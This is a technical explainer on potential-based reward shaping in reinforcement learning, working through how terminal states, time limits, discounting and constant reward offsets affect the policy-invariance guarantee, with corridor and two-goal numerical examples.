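# Terminal states, time limits and finite horizons in potential-based reward shaping

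## Episodes, returns and the shaping guarantee

Potential-based reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer adds a small extra reward to every step, computed from a "potential" that rates how promising each state is, to guide the program before it first succeeds. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that extra rewards of this form leave the best behaviour unchanged. Their proof covers tasks that never end and tasks that finish in a single state from which nothing more can happen. In practice, training mostly runs in short episodes that end at a goal, an accident or a time limit, and whether the guarantee holds for them depends on the potential of the last state.

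### A corridor with a goal at one end

A corridor has five cells in a row. From left to right, they are cells 1 to 4 and the goal G. The learning program, or agent, stands in one cell at a time, and that cell is the state. In each state the agent picks an action, left or right, and moves one cell that way (a move left from cell 1 leaves it where it is). After each step it receives a number, the reward, which is 1 for the step into G and 0 for every other step. A state has to include everything about the past that matters for the future. Sutton and Barto (2018) call this the Markov property in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. In the corridor, the current cell is enough to satisfy it. A task whose states have this property, with actions, rewards and fixed transition probabilities, is a Markov decision process.

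A policy gives a probability for each action in each state. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin in every cell. The score of a run is its return, which is the sum of its rewards after each is multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every earlier step. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight from cell 1 to G receives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. If it wastes two steps on the way, the return drops to 0.9⁵, about 0.59. Discounting therefore makes the shorter route better even though the agent is rewarded only for reaching G, whereas with γ = 1 both routes would have the same return.

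The value function V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s under a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is its expected return if it takes action a in s and then follows the policy. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and a star marks its values. Here the optimal policy is to go right, so V\*(4) = 1, V\*(3) = 0.9, V\*(2) = 0.81 and V\*(1) = 0.729. In cell 3, Q\*(3, right) is 0.9, while Q\*(3, left) is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, because the agent then has to walk back. An agent that knew Q\* could act optimally by picking the action with the higher Q\* in each cell.

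### Two ways for an episode to stop

An episode is one run from a starting state to a stop. Some stops are part of the task itself. G is a terminal state, so the task is over once the agent reaches it, and no reward can follow. Failures can be terminal too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a 9-by-9 grid with a line of lava and a single gap in it. An episode ends with a reward of 0 if the agent steps into the lava and a positive reward if it steps onto the goal.

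An episode can also end because of a time limit. A coin-tossing agent can wander up and down the corridor for a long time, so the designer caps the episode at, say, 20 steps and then returns the agent to the start from wherever it is. The lava grid has a cap of 324 steps. Gymnasium, a software library of training environments, has separate signals for the two endings. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* calls them termination (the agent reached a terminal state of the task) and truncation (something outside the task, typically a time limit, cut the episode off). The cell the agent occupies when time runs out is an ordinary cell, and the agent could still have received reward if the episode had continued.

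Some time limits are part of the task, as in a game with a fixed number of moves. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes time-limited tasks, where only the rewards before the limit count, from time-unlimited tasks, where the limit only resets the agent during training. How a learner should handle the cut-off depends on which kind of task the designer intends.

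### Why a terminal state is worth zero

The agent starts out ignorant of Q\*. It could wait for the end of every episode and average the returns it saw, but many algorithms take a shortcut called bootstrapping: they use the current estimate of the next state's value in place of the rewards not yet seen. Q-learning is the standard example. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes its update, after a step from s to s′ with reward r, as

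new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

where α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in s′.

Suppose the agent's estimate for going right from cell 3 is 0.5, its best estimate in cell 4 is 0.8, and α is 0.5. It steps from cell 3 to cell 4 and receives no reward. The target, the part in brackets, is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the new estimate is half of 0.5 plus half of 0.72, or 0.61. The agent has updated its estimate for cell 3 without having reached the goal in that episode.

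On its next step the agent enters G and receives 1. The target is now 1 + 0.9 × (value of G), and the value of G has to be zero because no rewards follow it. Sutton and Barto get the same result by treating the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives zero reward on every further step. The return is then the same whether the sum stops at the end of the episode or continues forever. The value also has to be set to zero in practice, because the agent never acts in G and so never updates its table entry for G. If that entry were 0.5, the target for the last step would be 1.45 instead of 1 in every episode, and no amount of experience would correct it. Grześ points out that planning methods, which compute a policy from a model of the task, also have to set the value to zero.

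If the corridor's time limit is used only for training and stops the agent in cell 4, 0.8 is still a reasonable estimate of the return that would have followed.

### Potentials and shaping rewards

In the corridor, an untrained agent receives only zero rewards until it reaches G by chance. This is a minor problem when G is four steps away, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents start twelve moves from the goal, cannot see the whole grid and receive no reward until they arrive. Rewards this rare are called "sparse", and they are the usual reason for shaping, in which the designer adds a denser signal that reflects whether the agent is making progress.

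The obvious signal, a bonus for each step in the right direction, can teach an agent to circle instead of reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a toy version in which each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. With a bonus of 3 for steps in the right direction and no discounting, circling forever yields a higher return than reaching the goal.

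Potential-based shaping charges for the way back. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, as a hint of how promising the state is, and adds to the task reward for a step from s to s′ the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to G, scaled so that cell 1 has −1. Cells 2, 3 and 4 then have −0.75, −0.5 and −0.25, and G has 0. Khabibullaev and Dandekar scale their distance potentials the same way. With γ = 0.9, a step from cell 3 to cell 4 earns 0.9 × (−0.25) + 0.5 = 0.275, and a step from cell 3 back to cell 2 earns 0.9 × (−0.75) + 0.5 = −0.175, so the agent gets a useful signal on its first move. Without discounting, a round trip earns no shaping reward because the rises and falls in potential cancel. With discounting, a loop can leave a small remainder, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward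 Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. But in a task that never ends, the discounted shaping rewards still sum to the same total for every policy that starts in the same state.

### The 1999 theorem

In any Markov decision process with a finite set of states, training on R + F instead of the task reward R leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged if F has the potential-based form. This property is called policy invariance. The designer needs no knowledge of the transition probabilities, and a poorly chosen Φ doesn't change which policies are optimal, though it may well slow learning. The exact conditions, as Klassen restates them, depend on γ.

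For γ below 1, the formula for F must hold in every state. The theorem does not treat endings separately in this case, so a goal is an ordinary state and the formula also applies to steps from the goal to itself. Bahrpeyma adds that Φ must be bounded for the infinite sum to converge, which a finite set of states ensures.

For γ = 1, an infinite sum of rewards may not converge, so Ng and colleagues make two further assumptions. First, there is an absorbing state s₀ that the agent can never leave and in which it gains no further reward. Second, the transitions are "proper", meaning that the agent reaches s₀ with probability 1 from any starting state and under any policy. The corridor does not meet the second condition, because an agent that always goes left stays in cell 1 forever. One of the grid worlds in the 1999 experiments does, because an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and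 otherwise goes in a random direction, so every policy eventually reaches the goal. Under these assumptions, the formula for F has to hold for steps out of every state except s₀.

The second half of the theorem covers any F that does not have the potential-based form. For such an F, there exist proper transitions and a reward function for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original. This follows the wording reproduced in *Robusta* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021), a paper on selecting input features for machine-learning models. A bonus without the potential-based form may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer loses the guarantee that it will be harmless in every task.

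The first half was not entirely new. In his course notes *Reward Shaping*, Mahajan (2025) credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975, called the "transformation method", and treats the partial converse as what Ng and colleagues added.

### The shifted value

The proof of invariance is short, and it gives the exact size of the change that shaping makes. It starts from the Bellman equation, by which an optimal Q-value equals the expected reward of the step plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state:

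Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The right-hand side now contains the shaped reward R + F, followed by γ times the best value of Q\* − Φ in the next state. So Q\* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task, which means that it is the optimal Q-value there. Using a prime for the shaped task,

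Q′\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′\*(s) = V\*(s) − Φ(s).

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so their ranking stays as it was. The corridor's numbers bear this out.

| Cell | Potential Φ | V\* without shaping | V\* with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.729 | 1.729 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 0.81 | 1.56 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |

In cell 3 the Q-values for right and left were 0.9 and 0.729. With shaping they are 1.4 and 1.229, still 0.171 apart.

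The same shift holds for the values of any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. It also suggests that V\* would be a good potential, because if Φ equalled V\*, every optimal value in the shaped task would be zero and the agent would have little left to learn. For their grid, where moves are unreliable and each step gives a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues used a rough approximation of V\*. They took minus the number of moves to the goal and divided it by 0.8, since an attempted move makes roughly 0.8 cells of progress. They report that potentials of this kind can cut learning time substantially.

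For γ = 1, the identity also requires Φ(s₀) = 0, but policy invariance does not. In Klassen's bicycle example, the absorbing state has a potential of 9. This only raises every shaped value by 9, because every policy eventually reaches that same state.

### Where the episode comes in

For γ below 1 there is no such condition, because of what happens after the agent arrives. Suppose the designer of the corridor had given G a potential of 1. In the endless version of the task, the agent stays in G forever, and each further step there gives a shaping reward of γ × 1 − 1 = −0.1. The discounted sum of these rewards is exactly −1, which is the shaped value that the identity assigns to G. A training program never includes these rewards, because it stops the episode on arrival and sets the value of G to zero, as it should for any terminal state.

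Forbes and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, accordingly describe the guarantee as proven only for tasks with an infinite horizon or a single absorbing state. Grześ objects more sharply that Ng and colleagues considered shaping rewards for actions taken in goal states, where the agent takes no actions, but never the potential of the goal, which enters the reward for the step before. This criticism is a little unfair in the undiscounted case, given the condition on Φ(s₀), but it is fair in the discounted case, which covers most practical training.

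A distance-based potential is zero at the goal. It is nonzero in the cell the agent occupies when the time limit is reached, and also in the lava unless the designer sets it to zero there. The agent's choices help determine in which of these states the episode ends, which raises the question of how much of the shaping guarantee still holds when episodes end.

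## How the shaping rewards add up to an end-state term

Most of the shaping rewards in an episode cancel. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters, and the next step subtracts the same amount as the agent leaves. This leaves the potential of the first state, which is subtracted, and the discounted potential of the last state, which is added. The last state's term depends on where and when the episode ends.

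### Three steps in the corridor

Suppose again that γ = 0.9 and that the designer gives G a potential of 1, with the other potentials as before. The agent starts in cell 2 and walks through cells 3 and 4 to G, so the potentials along its path are −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and 1. The table splits each discounted shaping reward into a part for the state the agent enters and a part for the state it leaves.

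| Step | Shaping reward | Discount | Part for the state entered | Part for the state left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.45 | +0.75 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.275 | 0.9 | −0.2025 | +0.45 |
| 4 to G | 1.15 | 0.81 | +0.729 | +0.2025 |

The cell 3 terms, −0.45 in the first row and +0.45 in the second, cancel. So do the cell 4 terms, −0.2025 in the second row and +0.2025 in the third. This leaves 0.75 for leaving cell 2 and 0.729 for entering G, so shaping adds 1.479 to the return for this episode. The task reward of 1 arrives on the third step and is discounted to 0.81, which brings the shaped return to 2.289.

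A detour changes only the contribution from entering G. If the agent first steps back to cell 1, the episode takes five steps instead of three, and the potentials of the cells along the way still cancel. Leaving cell 2 at the start still contributes 0.75, while entering G now contributes 0.9⁵, about 0.59.

### The general sum

Number the states of an N-step episode s_0 to s_N. (Ng and colleagues used s₀ for their absorbing state, but s_0 is the state in which the episode starts.) The agent takes no action in s_N, so the last reward belongs to the step out of s_{N−1}. Write r_k for the task reward on the step out of s_k, and U for the return from the task rewards alone. Grześ derives the shaped return in a few lines:

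shaped return = the sum of γ^k · [r_k + γΦ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k)] for k = 0 to N − 1

= U + [γΦ(s_1) + γ²Φ(s_2) + … + γ^N Φ(s_N)] − [Φ(s_0) + γΦ(s_1) + … + γ^(N−1) Φ(s_{N−1})]

= U + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0).

The second line groups the potentials of the states the agent enters in one bracket and those of the states it leaves in the other. Every term from γΦ(s_1) to γ^(N−1) Φ(s_{N−1}) appears in both brackets and cancels. The result holds for any potential and any γ, including γ = 1.

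The first-state term, −Φ(s_0), does not affect which policy is best, because s_0 is set before the agent acts. If episodes start in random states, the term varies from one episode to the next, but no policy can change it.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), a paper on making exploration bonuses safe, calls the end-state term, γ^N Φ(s_N), "implicitly action-dependent" because the agent can affect its final state. The agent can also affect N, which changes the discount on the final potential.

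This can matter even with a single goal because, as Grześ points out, a cap on the number of steps creates many possible last states. Suppose an agent starts in cell 1 of the corridor and is stopped after three steps. An agent that always goes right ends in cell 4, with an end-state term of 0.729 × (−0.25), about −0.18. One that always goes left is still in cell 1, and its term is −0.729. Neither agent has received any task reward, but their shaped returns are about 0.82 and 0.27. In this case the difference favours the behaviour the designer wants, because the potential is a good guide.

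### A choice between two endings

If the potentials are badly chosen, the end-state term can outweigh the task reward. In Grześ's example, the agent makes a single decision from a starting state with potential 0. One action leads to terminal state g1 with a reward of 0, and the other leads to terminal state g2 with a reward of 100, so the agent should choose g2. But the designer has given g1 a potential of 1000 and g2 a potential of 10.

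Each episode lasts one step, so the shaped returns are

- 1000γ for ending in g1, and
- 100 + 10γ for ending in g2.

The wrong ending has the higher total when 1000γ > 100 + 10γ. Subtracting 10γ from both sides gives 990γ > 100, or γ > 10/99, about 0.101. At γ = 0.1 the totals are 100 and 101, so g2's is still slightly higher. At γ = 0.99 they are 990 and 109.9.

More training does not help, because a Q-learner that tries both actions often enough will learn 990 and 109.9, the correct Q-values for the rewards it receives. Setting the value of both terminal states to zero is also correct.

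However, the agent prefers g1 only if γ times the difference between the two potentials exceeds 100, so at γ = 0.99 the potential of g1 has to exceed that of g2 by more than about 101. A smaller difference leaves the choice unchanged, and a potential that ranks g2 above g1 reinforces the right choice. Grześ adds that for any fixed γ, some potentials reverse the choice (except at γ = 0, where the end-state term vanishes). A designer who does not know in advance how much the endings differ in reward therefore cannot know which potentials are safe.

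### The missing repayment

The example does not refute the 1999 theorem, which for γ below 1 assumes that the task never ends. As in the endless corridor, an agent that stayed in g1 or g2 would receive a shaping reward on every further step:

F = γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N) = (γ − 1)Φ(s_N).

The first of these steps has a discount of γ^N, the next γ^(N+1), and so on. Together they contribute

γ^N (γ − 1)Φ(s_N) · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = γ^N (γ − 1)Φ(s_N) / (1 − γ) = −γ^N Φ(s_N),

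because the infinite series in the brackets equals 1/(1 − γ). This is the end-state term with its sign reversed, so the two cancel and only −Φ(s_0) is left.

The end-state term is thus like an advance that the agent repays in instalments for as long as it stays. With γ = 0.99, an agent in g1 loses 10 on every further step, and the discounted total of these losses is 990. An agent in g2 loses 0.1 per step, for a total of 9.9. After repayment the two endings are worth 0 and 100, as in the original task. A training program that stops the episode on arrival lets the agent keep the advance. (With a negative potential the signs are reversed, and the program withholds a refund.)

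Letting the episode run for a few steps after arrival would not solve the problem, because the end-state term shrinks slowly when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, it takes 69 further steps to halve.

Without discounting, (γ − 1) is zero, so the shaping rewards in an absorbing state never cancel the end-state term. For this case the 1999 theorem relies on its single absorbing state, which gives every policy the same final potential. The two-goal example has two absorbing states, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It would if the designer added one more state, with potential 0, to which both g1 and g2 lead. The steps out of g1 and g2 would then have shaping rewards of −1000 and −10, which would cancel the whole end-state term in one step.

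### The general condition

Averaging the identity over the episodes that a policy produces gives

expected shaped return = expected return + E[γ^N Φ(s_N)] − E[Φ(s_0)].

Shaping preserves the ranking of all policies if the expected end-state term, E[γ^N Φ(s_N)], does not depend on the agent's actions. Bahrpeyma similarly requires an action-independent boundary term. Only the term's average has to be independent of the actions, because policies are compared by their expected returns.

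The condition can fail harmlessly in a particular task, as in the two-goal example at γ = 0.1. But it is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible set of task rewards. If two policies have different expected end-state terms and all the task rewards are zero, every policy is optimal in the original task, but one of the two beats the other in the shaped task.

The condition holds in several situations:

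- In an endless discounted task with a bounded potential, γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows.
- If chance alone decides where and when the episode ends, individual episodes differ but the average is the same for every policy.
- If Φ counts as zero wherever an episode stops, the term disappears. This is the zero-terminal rule that Grześ recommends.

When γ = 1, giving all endings the same nonzero potential is enough to keep the end-state term from affecting which policy is optimal. With discounting, this is usually not enough, because the agent can still change the term by finishing earlier or later.

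Grześ also derives the condition using planning by linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted if γ is below 1. The constraints require the agent to leave each state as often as it enters it, apart from starts and endings. When Grześ adds the shaping rewards to the sum, the constraints cancel the potential of every state that the agent both enters and leaves.

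In an endless discounted task, the shaping rewards add up to minus the average potential of the starting states. This contains none of the unknowns, so the planner cannot change it by choosing another policy. In an undiscounted task with goals, the agent enters a goal but never leaves it, so the shaping rewards add up to the potential of each goal times the probability of ending there, summed over the goals. (This sum, like Grześ's formula, leaves out the constant −Φ(s_0), which does not affect the choice of policy.) In the two-goal example the sum is 1000p + 10(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing g1. The planner controls p, and raising it from 0 to 1 adds 990 to the sum but reduces the task reward by only 100.

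### What researchers knew before 2017

A slide from Grześ's 2017 conference talk lists three similar-sounding conditions. Ng and colleagues required the shaping reward to be zero on steps out of a goal, Grześ's doctoral thesis required it to be zero on steps into a goal, and the 2017 paper requires the goal's potential to be zero.

Without discounting, the goal can have any potential and still meet the condition attributed to Ng and colleagues, because a step from the goal to itself has a shaping reward of Φ − Φ = 0. With discounting, that step has a shaping reward of γΦ − Φ. Setting it to zero by hand would remove the rewards that, in an endless task, cancel the goal's potential and keep shaping from changing the optimal policy.

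The two-goal example dates from Grześ's (2010) thesis, *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis*. The thesis works through the example for γ = 1, where the totals are 1000 and 110, and proposes two remedies.

The first remedy was to give no shaping reward for the step into a goal. It works in the example only because both goals have the same predecessor. Suppose the agent must pass through an extra state on the way to each goal, and these states have potentials of 1000 and 10. The agent then collects the 1000 or the 10 one step earlier, no later shaping reward cancels it, and the undiscounted totals are again 1000 and 110. Grześ himself rejected the remedy for this reason in 2017.

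The second remedy was to initialize the value of each goal g to −Φ(g) instead of zero. The learner never updates the value of a goal, so this number stays fixed and cancels the goal's potential all at once. The thesis warns that the remedy may fail with discounting, and that in the example it fails for γ below 89/99. That threshold follows from using Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward, without the discount factor, a variant the same chapter tests. With the standard formula, the totals are 1000γ − 1000γ = 0 for g1 and 100 + 10γ − 10γ = 100 for g2, which is correct at every γ. The second remedy was therefore sound, although the thesis presents it as less reliable than the first.

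The zero-terminal rule also appeared in print before 2017, in work on games with several learning agents. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014; first published in 2011) includes Φ = 0 for every terminal state in its definition of the shaping reward. Grześ says that this was left without justification. The paper gives no reason where it introduces the rule and no example of what goes wrong without it, but one line of the proof uses it. Shaping shifts every Q-value by −Φ, and the value of a terminal state must be zero both before and after the shift, so its potential must be zero. This is the same problem as the missing repayment, expressed in Q-values.

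Later papers disagree about whom to credit. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* credits Eck and colleagues with first noting the problem. Their 2016 paper on planning with a limited horizon established invariance only as the horizon grows towards infinity, and Grześ's thesis had given the counterexample six years earlier. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits Ng and colleagues with the guarantee for episodes that end in an absorbing state with zero potential, whereas Bahrpeyma attributes the terminal condition to Grześ. Ng and colleagues' 1999 result requires a zero potential only for the exact shift in the Q-values at γ = 1.

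## What nonzero terminal potentials reward

If the states where episodes end have nonzero potentials, the end-state term γ^N Φ(s_N) acts as a reward for finishing. It can change which ending the agent seeks and, with discounting, how soon the agent finishes. In games with several agents, it can make a bad combination of choices stable, meaning that no agent gains by changing only its own choice.

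### Which ending the agent seeks

The equations of the linear program that Grześ uses for undiscounted tasks show what the prize amounts to. Write λ(s, a) for the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) for the probability that this action leads to s′. The expected arrivals in a state and departures from it are then

in(s′) = Σ λ(s, a) · T(s, a, s′), over all non-goal states s and all actions a

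out(s) = Σ λ(s, a), over all actions a.

The planner can choose any non-negative numbers λ(s, a) that meet three constraints:

- out(s) − in(s) = 0 for every state that is neither the start nor a goal,
- out(s_0) − in(s_0) = 1 for the starting state, and
- Σ in(g) = 1 over all goals g.

The first constraint makes the potentials of ordinary states cancel, and the second leaves −Φ(s_0) for the start. Nothing cancels the potentials of the goals, so the shaping rewards add up to

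Σ Φ(g) · in(g) − Φ(s_0), over all goals g.

Here in(g) is the probability that the episode ends in g, so without discounting, shaping is equivalent to a bonus of Φ(g) for ending in g.

Suppose an agent can reach a goal with a reward of 1 by a safe route, or by a shortcut on which it falls into lava one time in five. Lava ends the episode with a reward of 0, so the two routes have expected returns of 1 and 0.8. If the goal has a potential of 0 and the lava has a potential of L, the shortcut's shaped return is 0.8 + 0.2L (omitting the starting potential, which is the same for both routes). The agent prefers the shortcut if L is above 1. This threshold is the same for any nonzero chance of falling, because that chance scales the lost reward and the bonus equally. A distance-based potential is highest at the goal, so in this task it would only make the lava less attractive.

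### The same potential for every ending

If every goal has the same potential C, the bonus is C · Σ in(g). The third constraint sets this sum to 1, so every policy receives C and their ranking does not change. Grześ notes that, without discounting, equal potentials are the only nonzero goal potentials that cannot alter the policy.

But the third constraint assumes that every policy ends in a goal, and an agent whose episode never ends does not receive C. In the corridor with γ = 1, an agent that walks from cell 1 to G gets a task reward of 1 and shaping rewards totaling C − (−1), for a return of C + 2. An agent that keeps walking into the wall at the left end stays in cell 1 and receives nothing. If the designer sets C to −3, walking to G has a return of −1 and staying at the wall has a return of 0, so staying is optimal.

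This cannot happen if each step has a negative reward such as −1, because an endless run then has a return of minus infinity, which no finite C can offset. Grześ rules the problem out by assuming that undiscounted tasks either have a step limit or have negative rewards everywhere except at the goal. A step limit forces every episode to end, but the episode may stop in any of several ordinary states, and each of those would also need the potential C.

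### How soon the agent finishes

Once rewards are discounted, giving every terminal state the same nonzero potential C can change the optimal policy, because the end-state term γ^N C depends on the number of steps N the agent takes to finish. For γ = 0.99, the values of this term are as follows.

| Steps until the end | End-state term for C = 10 | End-state term for C = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.04 | −9.04 |
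| 100 | 3.66 | −3.66 |
| Never ends | 0 | 0 |

A positive C favours ending early, and a negative C favours delay. Suppose the agent can finish at step 10 with a reward of 1 or at step 100 with a reward of 5. The discounted task rewards are 0.91 and 1.85, so it should wait. With C = 10, the totals become 9.96 and 5.51, so it should take the smaller reward. Any C above about 1.74 reverses the choice.

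In the corridor, a positive C does no harm because the best policy is already to reach G as fast as possible, but a negative C can change the best policy. At γ = 0.9, arriving at G is worth 1 + 0.9C when the agent takes the last step. If C is below about −1.11, this value is negative, and the agent does best by never arriving.

The prize can also be written as a charge on time:

γ^N C = C − (1 − γ)C · (1 + γ + … + γ^(N−1)).

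The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is the return the agent would lose if each of its N steps carried a penalty of (1 − γ)C. For C = 10 and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.1 per step. A constant terminal potential therefore affects the ranking of policies in the same way as adding a constant to every reward.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Designers often add a constant c to every reward, for example to make all rewards negative or to bring their average to zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for γ below 1 this is potential-based shaping with the constant potential

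Φ(s) = c/(γ − 1),

because γΦ − Φ = (γ − 1)Φ = c. An offset of −0.1 at γ = 0.99 corresponds to a potential of 10 in every state, including the terminal ones.

In a task that never ends, the offset adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so it doesn't change their ranking. In an episode of N steps, it adds only c(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ). With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 0.96 for 10 steps and 6.34 for 100, so the longer episode gains more. For γ = 1, no constant potential produces the offset, since the formula for that potential would divide by zero. The offset then adds cN to the return and can change the best policy, although a constant terminal potential would not.

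*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses such offsets to influence exploration. A learner usually starts with value estimates near zero. A negative offset lowers the true values, so untried actions look better than tried ones and the agent explores more. A positive offset makes untried actions look worse, which can help when the agent must learn from a fixed dataset and cannot try them. The paper states that an offset leaves the optimal policy unchanged because it adds the same c/(1 − γ) to every Q-value.

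Müller and Kudenko object that this omits the requirement that terminal states have zero potential. Without that requirement, a constant offset can change the optimal policy in episodic tasks. They are right about the general claim, since the sum is c/(1 − γ) only if the rewards continue forever.

The objection matters less for some of the experiments. In Mountain Car, one of the exploration tasks, a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, and each step has a reward of −1. An offset of −0.5 changes this to −1.5, which multiplies every return by 1.5 and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In a maze that ends only at the goal, a negative offset encourages the agent to reach the goal sooner, as discounting already does.

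The results on fixed datasets are harder to interpret. The offset was usually +8, and +50 worked even better on one dataset from a simulated walking robot. In the standard versions of these robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, so a positive offset also rewards staying upright. At γ = 0.99, an offset of 8 is equivalent to a potential of −800 at every fall. Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to more cautious value estimates, but their experiments do not separate this from the changed incentive to keep the episode going.

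### Centring rewards without changing the task

Some algorithms choose the offset automatically. Differential temporal-difference methods keep a running estimate b of the average reward and subtract it from each reward. This removes a large constant that the algorithm would otherwise have to learn in every value estimate, but researchers had limited the technique to tasks that never end. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) explain in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that this is because subtracting a large enough constant makes it optimal to end the episode as fast as possible, and adding one makes it optimal to prolong it.

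Their solution is to treat the subtraction as shaping with a constant potential of b/(1 − γ) and to set the potential of terminal states to zero. The shaping reward is then

- −b for a step into an ordinary state, and
- −b/(1 − γ) for the step into a terminal state.

The last step includes all the penalties the agent would have received by staying in the terminal state forever. For b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the last penalty is 10, and the discounted totals are as follows.

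| Episode length | Total with 0.1 on every step | Total with 10 on the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.96 | 10 |
| 100 steps | 6.34 | 10 |
| Endless | 10 | 10 |

The correction matters most in a task where the only reward is −1 per step. If b is −1, subtracting it turns every reward into 0, and an agent that wanders forever does as well as one that goes straight to the goal. With the correction and γ = 0.9, the reward is −1 + 10 = 9 on the last step and 0 on all others. The agent again has a reason to arrive soon, and each policy's return is exactly 10 higher than in the original task.

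The correction takes one line of code. The learner still subtracts b on every step, but uses −b/(1 − γ) instead of zero as the value of a terminal state.

The potential b/(1 − γ) is undefined for γ = 1, so De Asis and colleagues also give a version with a potential of b. This version subtracts (1 − γ)b from the reward on each ordinary step and b on the last step, so without discounting only the last reward changes. Here b estimates a typical state value rather than a typical reward. For γ below 1, the two versions are equivalent if the learning rate for b is adjusted to match.

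The shaping argument assumes a fixed potential, but b changes during training. De Asis and colleagues therefore also describe b as a single number that the learner adds to all its value estimates except those of terminal states, which makes the method a form of ordinary temporal-difference learning with one extra weight. They use this to prove that the estimates converge for a fixed policy if the value function is linear in its weights and some standard conditions hold. The proof covers both γ < 1 and γ = 1, but not an agent that improves its policy as it learns.

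They first tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid with γ = 0.9, averaging over 100 runs. With a reward of −1 per step, centring clearly increased the rate at which the agent completed episodes. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, it made little difference. De Asis and colleagues had expected this contrast, because values vary more between states in the first task and centring saves the learner more work there.

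In larger tests with neural networks, centring improved results in four of five small video games and made little difference in the fifth, Breakout. It helped considerably with two of five simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, and did not worsen results for the other three. It also helped in a reaching task modified to give −1 per step.

They tuned the learning rate for b separately, and setting this rate to zero (with b starting at zero) gives the original algorithm, so it is unsurprising that the tuned version never did worse. The comparisons did not include centring without the correction for terminal states. The results are good evidence that centring can speed up learning in episodic tasks, but the support for the correction itself is mathematical.

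### A game with two agents

When several agents learn together, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. The usual counterpart of an optimal policy is then a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Shaping should not add or remove equilibria.

Grześ tests this on a small game from Devlin and Kudenko's *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011), which adapted it from Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*. The game takes two steps, and its two agents always receive the same reward. On the first step, agent 1 alone chooses between a safe branch and a risky one. The safe branch gives a reward of 9 whatever the agents do next. On the risky branch, both agents choose action a or b at the same time, and the reward is 10 if their choices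 match and −10 if they differ.

Matching on a and matching on b are both equilibria, but a mismatch is not, because either agent could raise the payoff from −10 to 10 by switching its action. Now suppose the episode ends after the second step, with γ = 1, and the mismatch state has a potential of M while all other states have a potential of 0.

| Outcome | Payoff | Payoff with shaping | With M = 25 |
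|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mismatch | −10 | M − 10 | 15 |
| Safe branch | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Suppose the agents take the risky branch and choose different actions, which gives them M − 10. If either one switches its action, they match and get 10. If agent 1 takes the safe branch instead, they get 9. Neither change is an improvement if M is at least 20. If M is above 20, each change makes the agents strictly worse off, so the mismatch is a new equilibrium. The two matching equilibria also disappear when M is above 20, since an agent can then gain by breaking a match. Grześ says only that M must be sufficiently large; the threshold of 20 is the difference between the payoffs for matching and mismatching. With discounting, the threshold becomes 20/γ, because the potential is multiplied by one more factor of γ than the payoff is.

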